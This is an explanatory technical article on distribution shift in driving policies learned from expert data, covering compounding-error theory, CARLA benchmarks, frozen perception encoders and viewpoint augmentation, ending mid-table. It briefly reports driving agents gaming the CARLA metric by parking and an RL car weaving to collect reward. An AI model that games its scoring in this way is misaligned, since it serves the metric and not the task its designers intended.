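# Distribution shift between expert driving data and learned driving policies, and viewpoint augmentation as a remedy

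## What does an expert's driving record leave out?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Driving policies learned from recordings are subject to a particular form of it because the recordings come from skilled drivers, who keep the car near the middle of the lane and pointed along it. Nearly every recorded image therefore shows the road from that position. A learned policy makes small mistakes, and after a few of them the car's camera is in a position that the recordings barely cover.

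*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dean Pomerleau already had to deal with this problem in 1989, when he built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University. ALVINN was a small neural network that learned to steer from a human driver's commands. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still lists the problem as one of the structural limits of learning to drive by imitation.

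### Policies, experts and where the data come from

A policy is the function, now a neural network, that maps what a car observes to what the car should do next. The learned agent is the car driven by that policy. PilotNet, NVIDIA's research system for steering on real roads, takes the image from one front camera as input. Early versions returned a steering angle, which was awkward because the path a given angle produces depends on the car's dynamics and the slope of the road. Later versions return a trajectory of 100 points spaced one metre apart, and a separate controller steers the car along it.

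Research in simulation often uses waypoints instead, which are the positions the car should occupy at fixed time intervals, such as every half second. Because they are spaced in time, waypoints determine speed as well as path. The policy also needs an input that indicates the route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) compare two such inputs, a navigation command such as "turn right at the next intersection" and a target point, which is a map location on the route. In their setting, target points lie in the centre of the lane and are 30 m apart on average.

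The expert is the person or program whose driving the policy learns to copy. PilotNet learned from professional drivers in instrumented cars. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a physical steering wheel and pedals, keeping below 60 km/h and avoiding collisions but ignoring traffic lights and stop signs. A policy that copies this driver perfectly will run red lights. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also counts scripted controllers and previously trained policies as experts. Scripted experts, or autopilots, are common in simulation, where they can read the true position of every car and the state of every traffic light directly from the simulator, while the learned agent has to rely on its sensors.

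Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn such a record into a policy. Engineers store pairs of observations and expert actions, show the network an observation, measure how far its output is from the expert's action, and adjust the weights to reduce the average error over the record. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs, and the network never drives during training.

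In reinforcement learning, the training data come from the agent's own driving, including the situations its mistakes lead to. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, rewarded a simulated car for holding the desired speed and staying near the middle of the lane. With only these two rewards, the car weaved from side to side, because weaving earned almost as much as going straight, so they added a third reward for pointing in the right direction. They ended each attempt when the car strayed more than 2 m from the lane centre, hit something, ran a red light or got stuck without cause.

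A reinforcement learning agent gathers plenty of off-centre experience, so Toromanoff and colleagues describe the method as free of the mismatch that affects imitation learning. Their own system was only partly free of it, because the part of the network that turned images into features had learned from an autopilot's driving. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of trial and error. Their system took 20 million frames to train, and collecting even the first million on a public road would be dangerous.

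### CARLA and the two ways of testing

Most of this work therefore happens in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced the simulator, used it to test three driving systems: a classic pipeline of separate modules, a network trained by imitation and a network trained by reinforcement learning. A public leaderboard now runs on the simulator. Entrants may use cameras, lidar, radar and a few other sensors, but the organisers ban anyone whose agent accesses the simulator's ground truth.

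The leaderboard's main metric is the driving score. For each route it multiplies the percentage of the route that the agent completes, $R$, by a penalty factor $P$ that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The formula for $P$ has changed, which matters to anyone comparing old results with new ones. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the factor by a fixed coefficient; under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, infractions add up in a denominator:

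$$P_{1.0}=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}\qquad\qquad P_{2.1}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. Suppose an agent completes 80% of a route, hits one pole and runs one red light. The old coefficients are 0.65 and 0.70, so $P$ is 0.455 and the driving score is 36.4. The new coefficients are 0.60 and 0.40, so $P$ is 0.5 and the score is 40. The CARLA team made the change because agents could score higher under the multiplicative rule by parking. Past a certain point, another infraction lowered the score more than completing the rest of the route raised it. Jaeger and colleagues, like other work of that period, report scores under a multiplicative penalty.

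Neither version of the metric penalizes driving off-centre within the lane. A car that drives 60 cm left of centre keeps a perfect score until it hits something or leaves the road.

A driving score requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's action moves the car and the next image shows the view from the car's new position. An open-loop test takes less work. It runs the policy over recorded frames and compares its outputs with the expert's, but those outputs have no effect on which frame comes next. Bojarski and colleagues built the Augmented Resimulator to run closed-loop tests with real video. At each step it takes the recorded frame nearest to the simulated car and warps it to approximate the view from the car's actual position. If the car strays too far for the warping to work, the tool counts a failure and returns the car to the middle of the road. Xu and colleagues describe the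 field as moving from offline metrics towards closed-loop benchmarks.

### Covariate shift

The reason why open-loop results can mislead fits into two formulas, here adapted from Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $\pi$ for the learned one, and let $\rho_{\pi^*}$ and $\rho_{\pi}$ be the distributions of states (positions, headings, surroundings) that each of them visits when it drives. Behaviour cloning minimises

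$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi^*(s))\big],$$

the average error $\ell$ over the expert's states. What a passenger cares about is the total cost of a drive of $T$ steps,

$$J(\pi)=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi}}\big[C(s)\big],$$

where $C(s)$ is the cost of being in state $s$. One can let $C$ be 1 whenever the learned action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise, and use the same rule for $\ell$. Then, apart from the factor $T$, the formulas differ only in the distribution under the expectation sign. An open-loop test on held-out recordings estimates the first average. A closed-loop test estimates the second.

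A policy's error on recorded data can be much lower than its error while driving. Suppose a policy errs on 1% of views from the lane centre and 60% of views from a metre to the side. If the record contains only centred views, the measured error is 1% in both training and open-loop testing. If the learned agent spends a tenth of its time a metre off centre and the rest in the centre, its error while driving is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. Testing on more held-out centred frames would make the 1% estimate more precise, but would not measure the off-centre errors.

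Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change between training and use while the right output for any given input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes it from concept shift, in which the right output for a given input changes. Taking a car from France to Britain is concept shift, because the car should now use the other lane when it sees the same empty two-lane road. Drifting a metre to the left is covariate shift, because there was always a correct response to that view, and the expert would have given it if the situation had come up.

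Covariate shift in driving involves feedback, because each action helps determine the next input, and so the states in $\rho_\pi$ depend on $\pi$. The textbook's example, training on photographs of cats and dogs and then testing on cartoons, has no such feedback, since the classifier's answers don't change the cartoons. Spencer and colleagues treat the feedback as the main cause of the whole problem. Small errors accumulate through it over a drive, and retraining the policy changes the distribution on which it will have to perform.

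### How little of the road the record covers

Bojarski and colleagues put the standard deviation of their human drivers' offset from the lane centre at typically 20 cm. If we assume that the offsets follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how rare off-centre views are, measured as the share of frames beyond any given distance.

| Distance from lane centre | Standard deviations | Frames at least this far out, on either side |
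|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1 | about 1 in 3 |
| 40 cm | 2 | about 1 in 22 |
| 60 cm | 3 | about 1 in 370 |
| 80 cm | 4 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 m | 5 | about 1 in 1.7 million |

The normal curve surely underestimates how often large offsets occur, since people swerve around potholes and doze off, and consecutive video frames are not independent. Even so, the table gives a fair idea of how quickly examples become scarce as the offset grows, and a metre is not an extreme offset. Toromanoff and colleagues put the lane border in CARLA 2 m from the centre, so a car 1.8 m wide that is a metre off-centre is still inside the lane, with 10 cm to spare.

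The standard statistical remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. Inputs that are rare in training but common in use then count for more. Suppose the learned agent's offsets also followed a normal curve, but with a standard deviation of 50 cm instead of 20. A frame recorded exactly 1 m off-centre would need a weight of roughly 14,500. On these assumptions, even with millions of training frames, PilotNet would learn about driving a metre off-centre from only a handful of images. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the method fails where the training probability is zero, because the weight becomes infinite.

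A scripted expert's driving record contains almost no examples of the car away from the lane centre or at an angle to the lane. Toromanoff and colleagues write that without extra measures the CARLA autopilot is "always perfectly in the middle of the lane with no rotation". On such data, their network for estimating the car's offset and its yaw error, the angle between its heading and the lane, could have output zero every time and been right. The expert that Jaeger and colleagues used follows a fixed path along the lane centre and changes lanes only at predefined places. Its data do vary in other ways, covering six simulated towns and speeds of 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h depending on the situation. Recording more hours of such driving adds streets, junctions and traffic, but does not change the camera's sideways position in the lane.

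In early experiments, Bojarski and colleagues found that networks trained only on views from cars aligned with the intended path had trouble predicting the right trajectory once the car was off-centre. The system could not recover from a run of errors, whether these came from the network, the controller or the road.

Viewpoint augmentation is meant to fill this gap by adding training images of the road as it would look from a camera shifted sideways or turned away from the expert's position. Each added image has a label adjusted to the new viewpoint. For example, a view from the left of the lane is labelled with a path back to the centre.

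## Why do small errors grow when a policy trained by imitation drives?

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s along a straight lane, pointing half a degree to the left. It moves sideways at 10 × sin 0.5°, or about 9 cm per second. If nothing corrects the heading, the car is 20 cm from the lane centre after a little over 2 seconds and 1 m from it after about 11. PilotNet's human drivers were often 20 cm off-centre, but their recordings contain practically no examples of a car returning from 1 m off-centre.

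A constant steering error is worse, because the heading error itself grows. A car that turns by an unwanted tenth of a degree every second is only 22 cm off after 5 seconds, but after 11 seconds it is more than 1 m off and points more than a degree away from the lane.

The explanation so far is purely geometric and assumes that the policy's error stays the same size. In practice the view changes as the car drifts, and the policy may make larger errors when the view is unfamiliar. Most of the theory deals with how much the errors can grow as a result.

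### The quadratic bound

The classical result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in the form that later papers cite. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits in a drive of $T$ steps. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the total cost $J$ satisfies

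$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

The bound follows from a counting argument. Start the policy and the expert in the same state. As long as the policy picks the expert's actions, it visits the expert's states and pays the expert's costs. Write $\epsilon_i$ for the error probability at step $i$ on the expert's states, so that the $\epsilon_i$ average to $\epsilon$. The probability that the policy has made its first error by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t$. After that error the car could be anywhere, and at worst the policy pays 1 at every remaining step where the expert would have paid 0. The extra cost at step $t$ is therefore no more than the probability that an error has already happened, and adding up the steps gives

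$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}T\epsilon\;=\;T^2\epsilon .$$

If $T=100$, which is 10 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and $\epsilon=0.001$ at every step, the double sum is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 units of cost out of a possible 100. The formula $T^2\epsilon$ gives 10 because the last step in deriving it bounds the sum loosely. If something corrected every error immediately, each error would add at most one unit and the total would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive doubles this total to 0.2, but raises the double sum from about 5 to about 20.

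The quadratic growth eventually stops, because the total cost of a drive of $T$ steps is at most $T$. At 1,000 steps and the same error rate, $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,000, which equals that maximum, so the bound is no longer informative.

Ross and colleagues point to problems where the expected number of mistakes does grow this fast. In one, a model predicts a sequence, receiving the correct previous output during training but its own previous output in use. Their formula for this case gives 4.7 expected mistakes at $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, close to the 5 above.

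The derivation counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error, however small the difference, and caps the cost of each step. It takes $\epsilon$ to be the true error rate on the expert's states, which may be higher than the rate on the training frames. It assumes nothing about what the policy does after its first error, so it has to allow for a policy that never recovers. This is too pessimistic for a car 20 cm off-centre, since human recordings contain plenty of recoveries from there, but it is reasonable for a car a metre off-centre whose policy has not learned what to do there.

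Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound. Let $u$ be the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over from the next step. If the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. An expert can bring a car back from a small offset in perhaps 2 seconds, or 20 steps, which would make $u$ about 20 and the bound about 2.

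The catch is where $\epsilon$ comes from. The gentler bound needs a low error rate on the learned agent's own states, and recordings of the expert can't establish one. It does a policy no good that the expert could recover easily, if the recordings never show the expert doing so. This is the reasoning behind DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learned agent reaches. (Spencer and colleagues, when they restate the $T^2\epsilon$ theorem, put the error rate on the learner's states too. The original puts it on the expert's, and the difference matters, because only the original starts from something that recordings can measure.)

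### When the expert's data cover the mistakes

Spencer and colleagues observe that behaviour cloning often works well despite the quadratic bound. They sort imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the policy class (the set of policies the network could represent) contains the expert and whether the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learned agent will visit.

If the policy class contains the expert, enough data will reduce $\epsilon$ to zero, leaving no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime. They found that the imitation benchmarks popular at the time fell in this regime and that plain behaviour cloning solved them, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a method can cope with growing errors.

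If the policy class does not contain the expert, some error always remains. Its effect depends on $C$, the largest ratio, over all states, of the learned agent's probability of being in a state to the expert's. When $C$ is finite, which is called the Goldilocks regime, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. In this regime, a simulator and the existing recordings are enough to remove the factor $C$ without further input from the expert. In the hard regime, the learned agent reaches states that the expert never visits, so $C$ is infinite and only the $T^2\epsilon$ bound remains.

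Lane keeping seems to fall partly in the Goldilocks regime and partly in the hard one. With the normal curves assumed earlier for the offsets of the human driver (standard deviation 20 cm) and the learned agent (50 cm), the ratio of the agent's density to the human's is about 18 at an offset of 60 cm and passes 100 at about 73 cm. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $u=1$, a car that never strays beyond 60 cm has a bound of 1.8. For a car that strays past 73 cm, $TCu\epsilon$ is larger than $T^2\epsilon$, so the coverage of the human data no longer improves the bound. The ratio would still rise steeply under most reasonable changes to the assumed curves. If the expert is a script that holds the exact lane centre, any offset puts the car in the hard regime.

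### When longer drives carry no penalty

Quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many recorded drives a policy needs, instead of how much extra cost a given $\epsilon$ causes. For $n$ recorded drives and $|\Pi|$ policies that training can choose from, the standard analysis bounds the extra cost at order $T^2\log|\Pi|/n$, while Foster et al. prove a bound of order $T\log|\Pi|/n$. If the cost of a whole drive has a fixed cap, such as 1 for a crash at any point, the bound does not depend on $T$.

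The worked example shows why this is possible. A policy that errs on 0.1% of steps, with the errors spread evenly, makes at least one error in nearly 10% of 100-step drives. In about 95 of 1,000 recorded expert drives, then, it would choose differently from the expert at least once. If another available policy matches the expert everywhere, training will select that one instead. Any remaining errors must be in kinds of drive too rare to appear in the record, and making every drive longer does not make those kinds more common.

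Foster and colleagues make this precise by counting drives that contain any disagreement between the expert and the learned policy, rather than counting the steps where they disagree. The expected count is the same whichever one is driving, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. This measure of error therefore doesn't grow in moving from the expert's states to the learner's.

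Their result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains this expert, a single set of parameters for all time steps, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability. A driving network meets the parameter condition because the same weights process every frame. A scripted expert is deterministic if its input includes the simulator's state, but human drivers are not deterministic. For experts who vary their actions, Foster and colleagues show that the number of drives needed can grow as $T^2$ again, even when the policy class contains only two policies.

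The condition most likely to fail is that the policy class contains the expert. A scripted expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and no function of the camera image can reproduce that. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such mismatches in CARLA. They limited the expert to information that the policy's sensors could supply and made it more cautious where those sensors are unreliable, then retrained the same network on the same amount of data. The expert's performance did not change, but the network's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 km, and only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 m.

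If the horizon penalty returns when no available policy matches the expert, we would expect a larger gain on longer routes. Foster and colleagues confirm that the penalty does return under one common measure of mismatch. But the comparison is far from clean, because the two benchmarks also differ in towns and traffic situations, and a score that multiplies penalties falls faster on a long route whatever the cause.

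Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer runs did not significantly widen the gap to the expert. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so it was able to represent the expert's policy. They also built a toy driving task in which a car advances one cell per step and may stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. The car has no heading, so it can't drift the way a real car does. Performance on this task got slightly worse with longer horizons, which they attributed to the task requiring a more complex policy.

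### Steering is a continuous quantity

Both the quadratic bound and Foster and colleagues' improvement depend on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A network can do this when it chooses between "left", "right" and "stay", but a steering angle will always be off in some decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can estimate a function to within an error of about $1/n$ from $n$ noiseless examples and still never match it exactly. That makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1 and the classical bound uninformative. Counting an angle as correct when it is within a degree of the expert's would not solve this, because the car at the start of this section went a metre off course with an error of half a degree.

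With continuous actions, whether a small deviation grows depends on how the policy responds to it. Two policies that steer perfectly at the lane centre both have zero error on recordings from a perfectly centred expert, even if one shrinks any offset by 5% per step and the other enlarges it by 5%. After 100 steps, the first policy has reduced an initial offset of 1 cm to less than 0.1 mm, while the second has increased it to 1.3 m.

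Simchowitz and colleagues base a proof on this ambiguity. They construct two small linear systems and an expert for each. The recorded runs lie along a single axis, where the two systems and their experts behave identically, so no recording can show which system produced it. Away from the axis, the experts respond with opposite signs. At the largest setting of the construction's parameter, one expert applies a correction of −1.5 times the offset and the other applies +0.875 times the offset. Each response returns its own system to the axis in one step, but makes the offset in the other system grow by a factor of about 2.4 per step. A linear policy that reproduces the recorded actions must use one response for both systems, and even the best compromise lets the offset grow by 19% per step in one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, because each is stable without control, but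 it would fail to imitate the expert.

The full theorem covers smooth nonlinear systems. It applies to any method that learns only from expert data and returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that does not depend on the state. For every such method, there is a problem on which the policy's error when it runs for $T$ steps is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130.

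A steering network fits part of this description, because its output is continuous and usually smooth enough, and plain behaviour cloning trains it only on the recordings. But the theorem concerns systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, and a car with its wheel held still does not drift back into its lane. Lacking that stability hardly makes the car safer. For systems that may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove error growth of order $2^T$, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. Their proof requires $T\le\tfrac12 e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, so a horizon of 100 steps needs at least 43 of them, while six are enough for a basic description of how a car moves in its lane. The two theorems therefore show that low error on the expert's states cannot rule out exponential growth in general, but they do not show that it must occur in a lane-keeping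 car.

Both results also require a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, but engineers know which way a car goes when the wheel turns left. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. A camera-based policy mainly lacks the link between an off-centre image and the car's position, and camera geometry supplies at least part of that link. Viewpoint augmentation relies on knowledge of both the dynamics and the camera geometry, so these impossibility results do not apply to it directly.

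Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning of a smooth expert avoids the exponential factor if the expert can stabilise the system and its data are sufficiently spread out around its path. Execution error then grows only in proportion to $T$. Random noise in the expert's actions can provide the spread. The narrower the spread, the more accurate the policy has to be on the expert's states before the guarantee applies. Data from a scripted car that follows the lane centre exactly have no sideways spread, so the guarantee does not cover a policy trained on them.

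### Low error on recordings, poor driving

An open-loop score averages the size of the errors and usually ignores how they combine. For example, two policies whose heading is always wrong by half a degree have the same mean absolute error. If one errs to the left and to the right on alternate steps, ten times a second, it never gets more than about a centimetre off course. If the other always errs to the left, it is a metre off course after 11 seconds. An open-loop test also doesn't measure how a policy responds to off-centre views, which was the difference between the two policies in the 5% example.

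Nguyen and colleagues describe a related failure in an earlier CARLA network, which used the target point to predict its path but not its speed. In the training data, the car is always on its route, so path and speed agree. Once the car leaves the route, the predicted path bends sharply towards the target point, but the predicted speed is still suited to a gentler bend. This failure would not show up on recorded frames. The target point also hides some of the error growth in CARLA, because steering towards it brings a stray car back even if the policy has not inferred from the image that the car is off-centre. When Nguyen and colleagues weakened the policy's tendency to steer towards the target point, most kinds of infraction became rarer, but route deviations became more frequent.

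Error on held-out expert data can even fall while performance in execution gets worse. This happened within a single training run when Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network by behaviour cloning on their difficult stable system. Foster and colleagues saw a milder mismatch with their walking robot, where some policies trained on squared error had nearly the same validation loss but clearly different rewards.

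In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot, compare three steering policies trained on human driving videos. One learned from the recordings alone. The other two were trained in simulators built from such videos, where their own actions determined the next image. One simulator shifted real frames to a new viewpoint, and the other generated new frames with a learned model. The open-loop test measured the error of the predicted trajectory on 1,500 held-out recordings. The closed-loop tests, in a separate simulator called MetaDrive, started the car with small offsets and checked whether it settled into a sensible lane position or completed a lane change.

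| Training | Open-loop trajectory error | Lane-position tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Practice with shifted real frames | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Practice with generated frames | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest open-loop error but failed most of the driving tests, so choosing among the three policies by held-out error would have meant picking the wrong one. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because Goff and colleagues report only one set of results per policy. The practice simulators also varied how the vehicle responded to steering, for instance by adding delays, so off-centre views may not fully explain why the two policies trained there did better.

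All three policies used a frozen encoder to turn images into features and a smaller network to choose an action from those features. Practice trained only the smaller network, yet the car then recovered from every small offset in the lane-position tests. This suggests that the encoder's features already contained enough information about the car's position, and that the policy trained on recordings had never learned to use it.

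## Why does perception trained on expert driving fail a reinforcement learning agent?

The frozen encoder at comma.ai held enough information about the car's position for the rest of the network, called the head, to learn through practice how to correct small offsets. If an encoder lacks that information, practice helps much less. This is often a risk in reinforcement learning, because engineers train the encoder beforehand on an expert's driving and let only the head learn from reward.

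Reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own states, but with a frozen encoder only the head benefits from this. Write $\phi$ for the encoder and $h$ for the head, so that the action on an image $x$ is $h(\phi(x))$. Leaving out details such as discounting, the two phases of training solve

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell_{\text{perc}}(\phi;x)\big]\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \max_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{h\circ\phi}}\big[r(x)\big].$$

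Here $\ell_{\text{perc}}$ is the error in the encoder's predictions, such as the position of the lane markings, $r$ is the reward, and $\rho$ is the distribution of images that a driver sees on the road. Training averages the perception error over the expert's views and the reward over the agent's, and $\phi$ stays fixed in the second phase.

### An encoder trained on an autopilot's driving

Toromanoff and colleagues built their CARLA agent in these two phases. They trained the encoder, a standard 18-layer image network called ResNet-18, with supervised learning on about 1 million frames. They collected these frames from an autopilot, mainly in one town with American traffic lights and one with European ones.

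The network took four consecutive frames from a single front camera. Each frame was 288 × 288 pixels, because traffic lights were invisible in the 84 × 84 images then usual in reinforcement learning. The main outputs were the state of the traffic light and a semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to one of six classes: moving obstacles, traffic lights, road markings, road, pavement and background. The network also predicted the distance to the light, whether the car was in an intersection, and the car's offset and angle in the lane.

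For the second phase, Toromanoff and colleagues discarded these predictions and kept the features used to make them, a grid of 4 × 4 cells with 512 numbers in each. They call these features "implicit affordances". An affordance is a fact about the scene that bears directly on driving, such as the distance to the lane centre. It is implicit here because the head receives the features rather than the predicted distance. The head, the only part that learned from reward, chose among 36 or 108 combinations of steering with throttle or brake.

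They froze the encoder for two reasons. First, they considered the reward, a single number per step, too weak a signal to train a network of 30 million weights, whereas segmentation gives a target for every pixel. Second, freezing the encoder saved memory. Their algorithm learns from a replay memory, a store of past experience that usually holds about a million steps. With their larger images, it would have needed about 210 GB instead of 6 GB. Storing features instead of images cut the requirement about twentyfold, but this requires a frozen encoder because stored features go out of date when the encoder changes.

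Toromanoff and colleagues tested the first reason by training three networks from scratch on reward alone. They measured the share of intersections that an agent crossed on ten test routes with ten intersections each. All three stayed below 10%, and the researchers stopped training them after 10 million steps. Agents with the frozen encoder had reached only about 25% by then, on average over six runs, and reached 64% at 20 million steps. The networks trained from scratch might also have improved later, though they were clearly behind. None of these runs started from the trained encoder and let the reward adjust it further, which would have directly tested whether reward can repair faulty features.

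### What the features leave out

Each training attempt started in the lane and could continue until the car was 2 m from the centre. An untrained agent steers roughly at random, so it soon reaches all kinds of offsets and angles within that limit, none of which appear in the autopilot's frames.

A rough calculation shows how small a shift the encoder would have to detect. A camera with a 90° field of view and an image 288 pixels wide has a focal length of 144 pixels. Moving it 1 m to the side shifts a lane marking 10 m ahead by about 14 pixels, and one 5 m ahead by about 29. Each cell of the final 4 × 4 grid corresponds to a block of 72 pixels, so the marking often stays in the same cell, and the values in that cell have to encode the shift. On straight roads, the autopilot's frames provide little training signal for this because the markings always appear in the same places. Curves and junctions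 move the markings, but they also change the rest of the image.

Suppose the features are the same for a car 60 cm left of centre and a car 60 cm right of it. The head must treat both cars alike. Steering right might raise the later reward by 1 for the car on the left and lower it by 1 for the car on the right, while steering left does the opposite. If the agent meets the two situations equally often, its estimate for either action settles at 0. The reward contains the missing information, since its lane-position term falls from 0 in the middle of the lane to −1 at 2 m. But because the features are identical, the learning algorithm averages the different rewards as if they were noise.

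Features can also be wrong while still differing from one another. An encoder might treat a kerb as a lane marking whenever the car is far to the right. If the error is consistent, a head trained by reinforcement learning can cope by learning to steer left when it sees the odd pattern. A head trained only on the expert's recordings has no chance to learn this link. The odd patterns probably differ between streets and weather conditions, so the agent would have to learn many of them separately, from a weak signal.

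Some experiments by Toromanoff and colleagues are relevant here, although they varied the encoder's training tasks and not its viewpoints. Without the traffic-light task, the average over five runs fell from 64% of intersections to 27%. Without segmentation, it fell to 42% over two runs. Reward did not make up for what the encoder had failed to learn, even though running a red light always ended the attempt with a penalty of −1. An agent whose encoder had not learned the state of the lights passed only 80% of them correctly, compared with 98% for an agent with the full encoder.

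The loss was only partial, because the agent still did better than random behaviour, which would have passed 25% of the lights correctly. Toromanoff and colleagues guess that the features picked up some information about the colour of the lights from segmentation, which had a class for traffic lights. Features can therefore contain more than the training tasks require, and an encoder trained on centred views could likewise retain some information about lane position. They also tried an encoder with random weights, and that agent crossed no intersections. Random features probably still retain much of the image, so it seems the information must also be in a form that a small head can use.

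### Moving the camera around the autopilot

Toromanoff and colleagues write that agents drove poorly with an encoder trained only on the autopilot's views, particularly once they started leaving the middle of the lane. To give the encoder off-centre views as well, they moved the camera around the autopilot while collecting data, without changing how the autopilot drove. CARLA can produce the correct segmentation for any camera position, and these images need no steering label because the head learns to steer later, from reward.

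Moving the camera also made it possible to train the encoder to predict lane offset and rotation. On centred frames, both values are always zero, so a network can be right every time by setting the weights of its last layer to zero, after which these tasks no longer change the encoder. If the camera's offset instead varies evenly between 1 m left and 1 m right, a network that always outputs zero has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 58 cm, and it can do better only by extracting the offset from the image. For rotations of up to 5° either way, the corresponding error is 2.9°. The images don't need to be labelled by hand, because the offset and rotation are known when the camera is moved.

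The resulting agent won the camera-only track of CARLA's driving challenge, and Toromanoff and colleagues call the augmentation "mandatory" for good performance. Their only evidence for this is a remark that performance was poor without it. Their tables contain no run without the augmentation, and they do not give the size of the camera shifts. Even a run without the moved camera would not have shown whether the off-centre images or the two additional training tasks caused any improvement, because the moved camera supplies both.

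A frozen encoder can also fail for reasons other than viewpoint. Toromanoff and colleagues trained a second agent for a CARLA benchmark, using a new encoder trained on only one town and a limited range of weather. The agent braked indefinitely in front of sun reflections that the encoder had classified as moving obstacles. Another remedy for unfamiliar views is to retrain the encoder on frames from the agent's own driving.

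### How strongly perception depends on the camera's pose

*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023) reports more detailed measurements for networks that turn a camera image into a map of the surrounding objects as seen from above. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true objects overlap, divided by the area that either covers. A perfect map has an IoU of 1.

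Researchers mounted a virtual front camera in 36 ways in the CARLA driving simulator. They changed its pitch (tilt up or down) and its yaw (turn left or right) by up to 20° in either direction, in steps of 4°, and raised it by up to 30 inches (76 cm). They trained two kinds of network on 25,000 images from the original mounting and tested them on 5,000 images from each of the others, in a different town. For comparison, they also trained a network on each new mounting. The accuracy of the networks trained on the original mounting dropped quickly in most cases, even for small changes. For example, changing the pitch by 10° lowered IoU (intersection over union) by 17%. One of the networks, Lift-Splat-Shoot, was much less sensitive to height than to angle.

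In a second experiment, Klinghoffer and colleagues trained a network called Cross View Transformers on 30,000 real images and tested it with a photorealistic simulator. The network receives the camera's mounting parameters (its position and angle on the car) as an extra input. They tried three remedies for a new mounting. The simplest was to keep giving the network the original mounting parameters, although these were no longer correct. The second was to randomly rotate the mounting parameters and object labels together, without changing the training images. The third was viewpoint augmentation, transforming some or all of the training images to show the view from the new camera.

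| Change to the camera | No remedy (IoU) | Viewpoint augmentation (IoU) | Random rotation of parameters and labels (IoU) | Original mounting parameters (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | – | 0.155 | 0.170 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.078 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.141 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.173 | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| 1.5 m in depth | 0.017 | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
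| 0.2 m in height | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.145 | 0.175 |
| 0.8 m in height | 0.003 | 0.214 | 0.132 | 0.170 |
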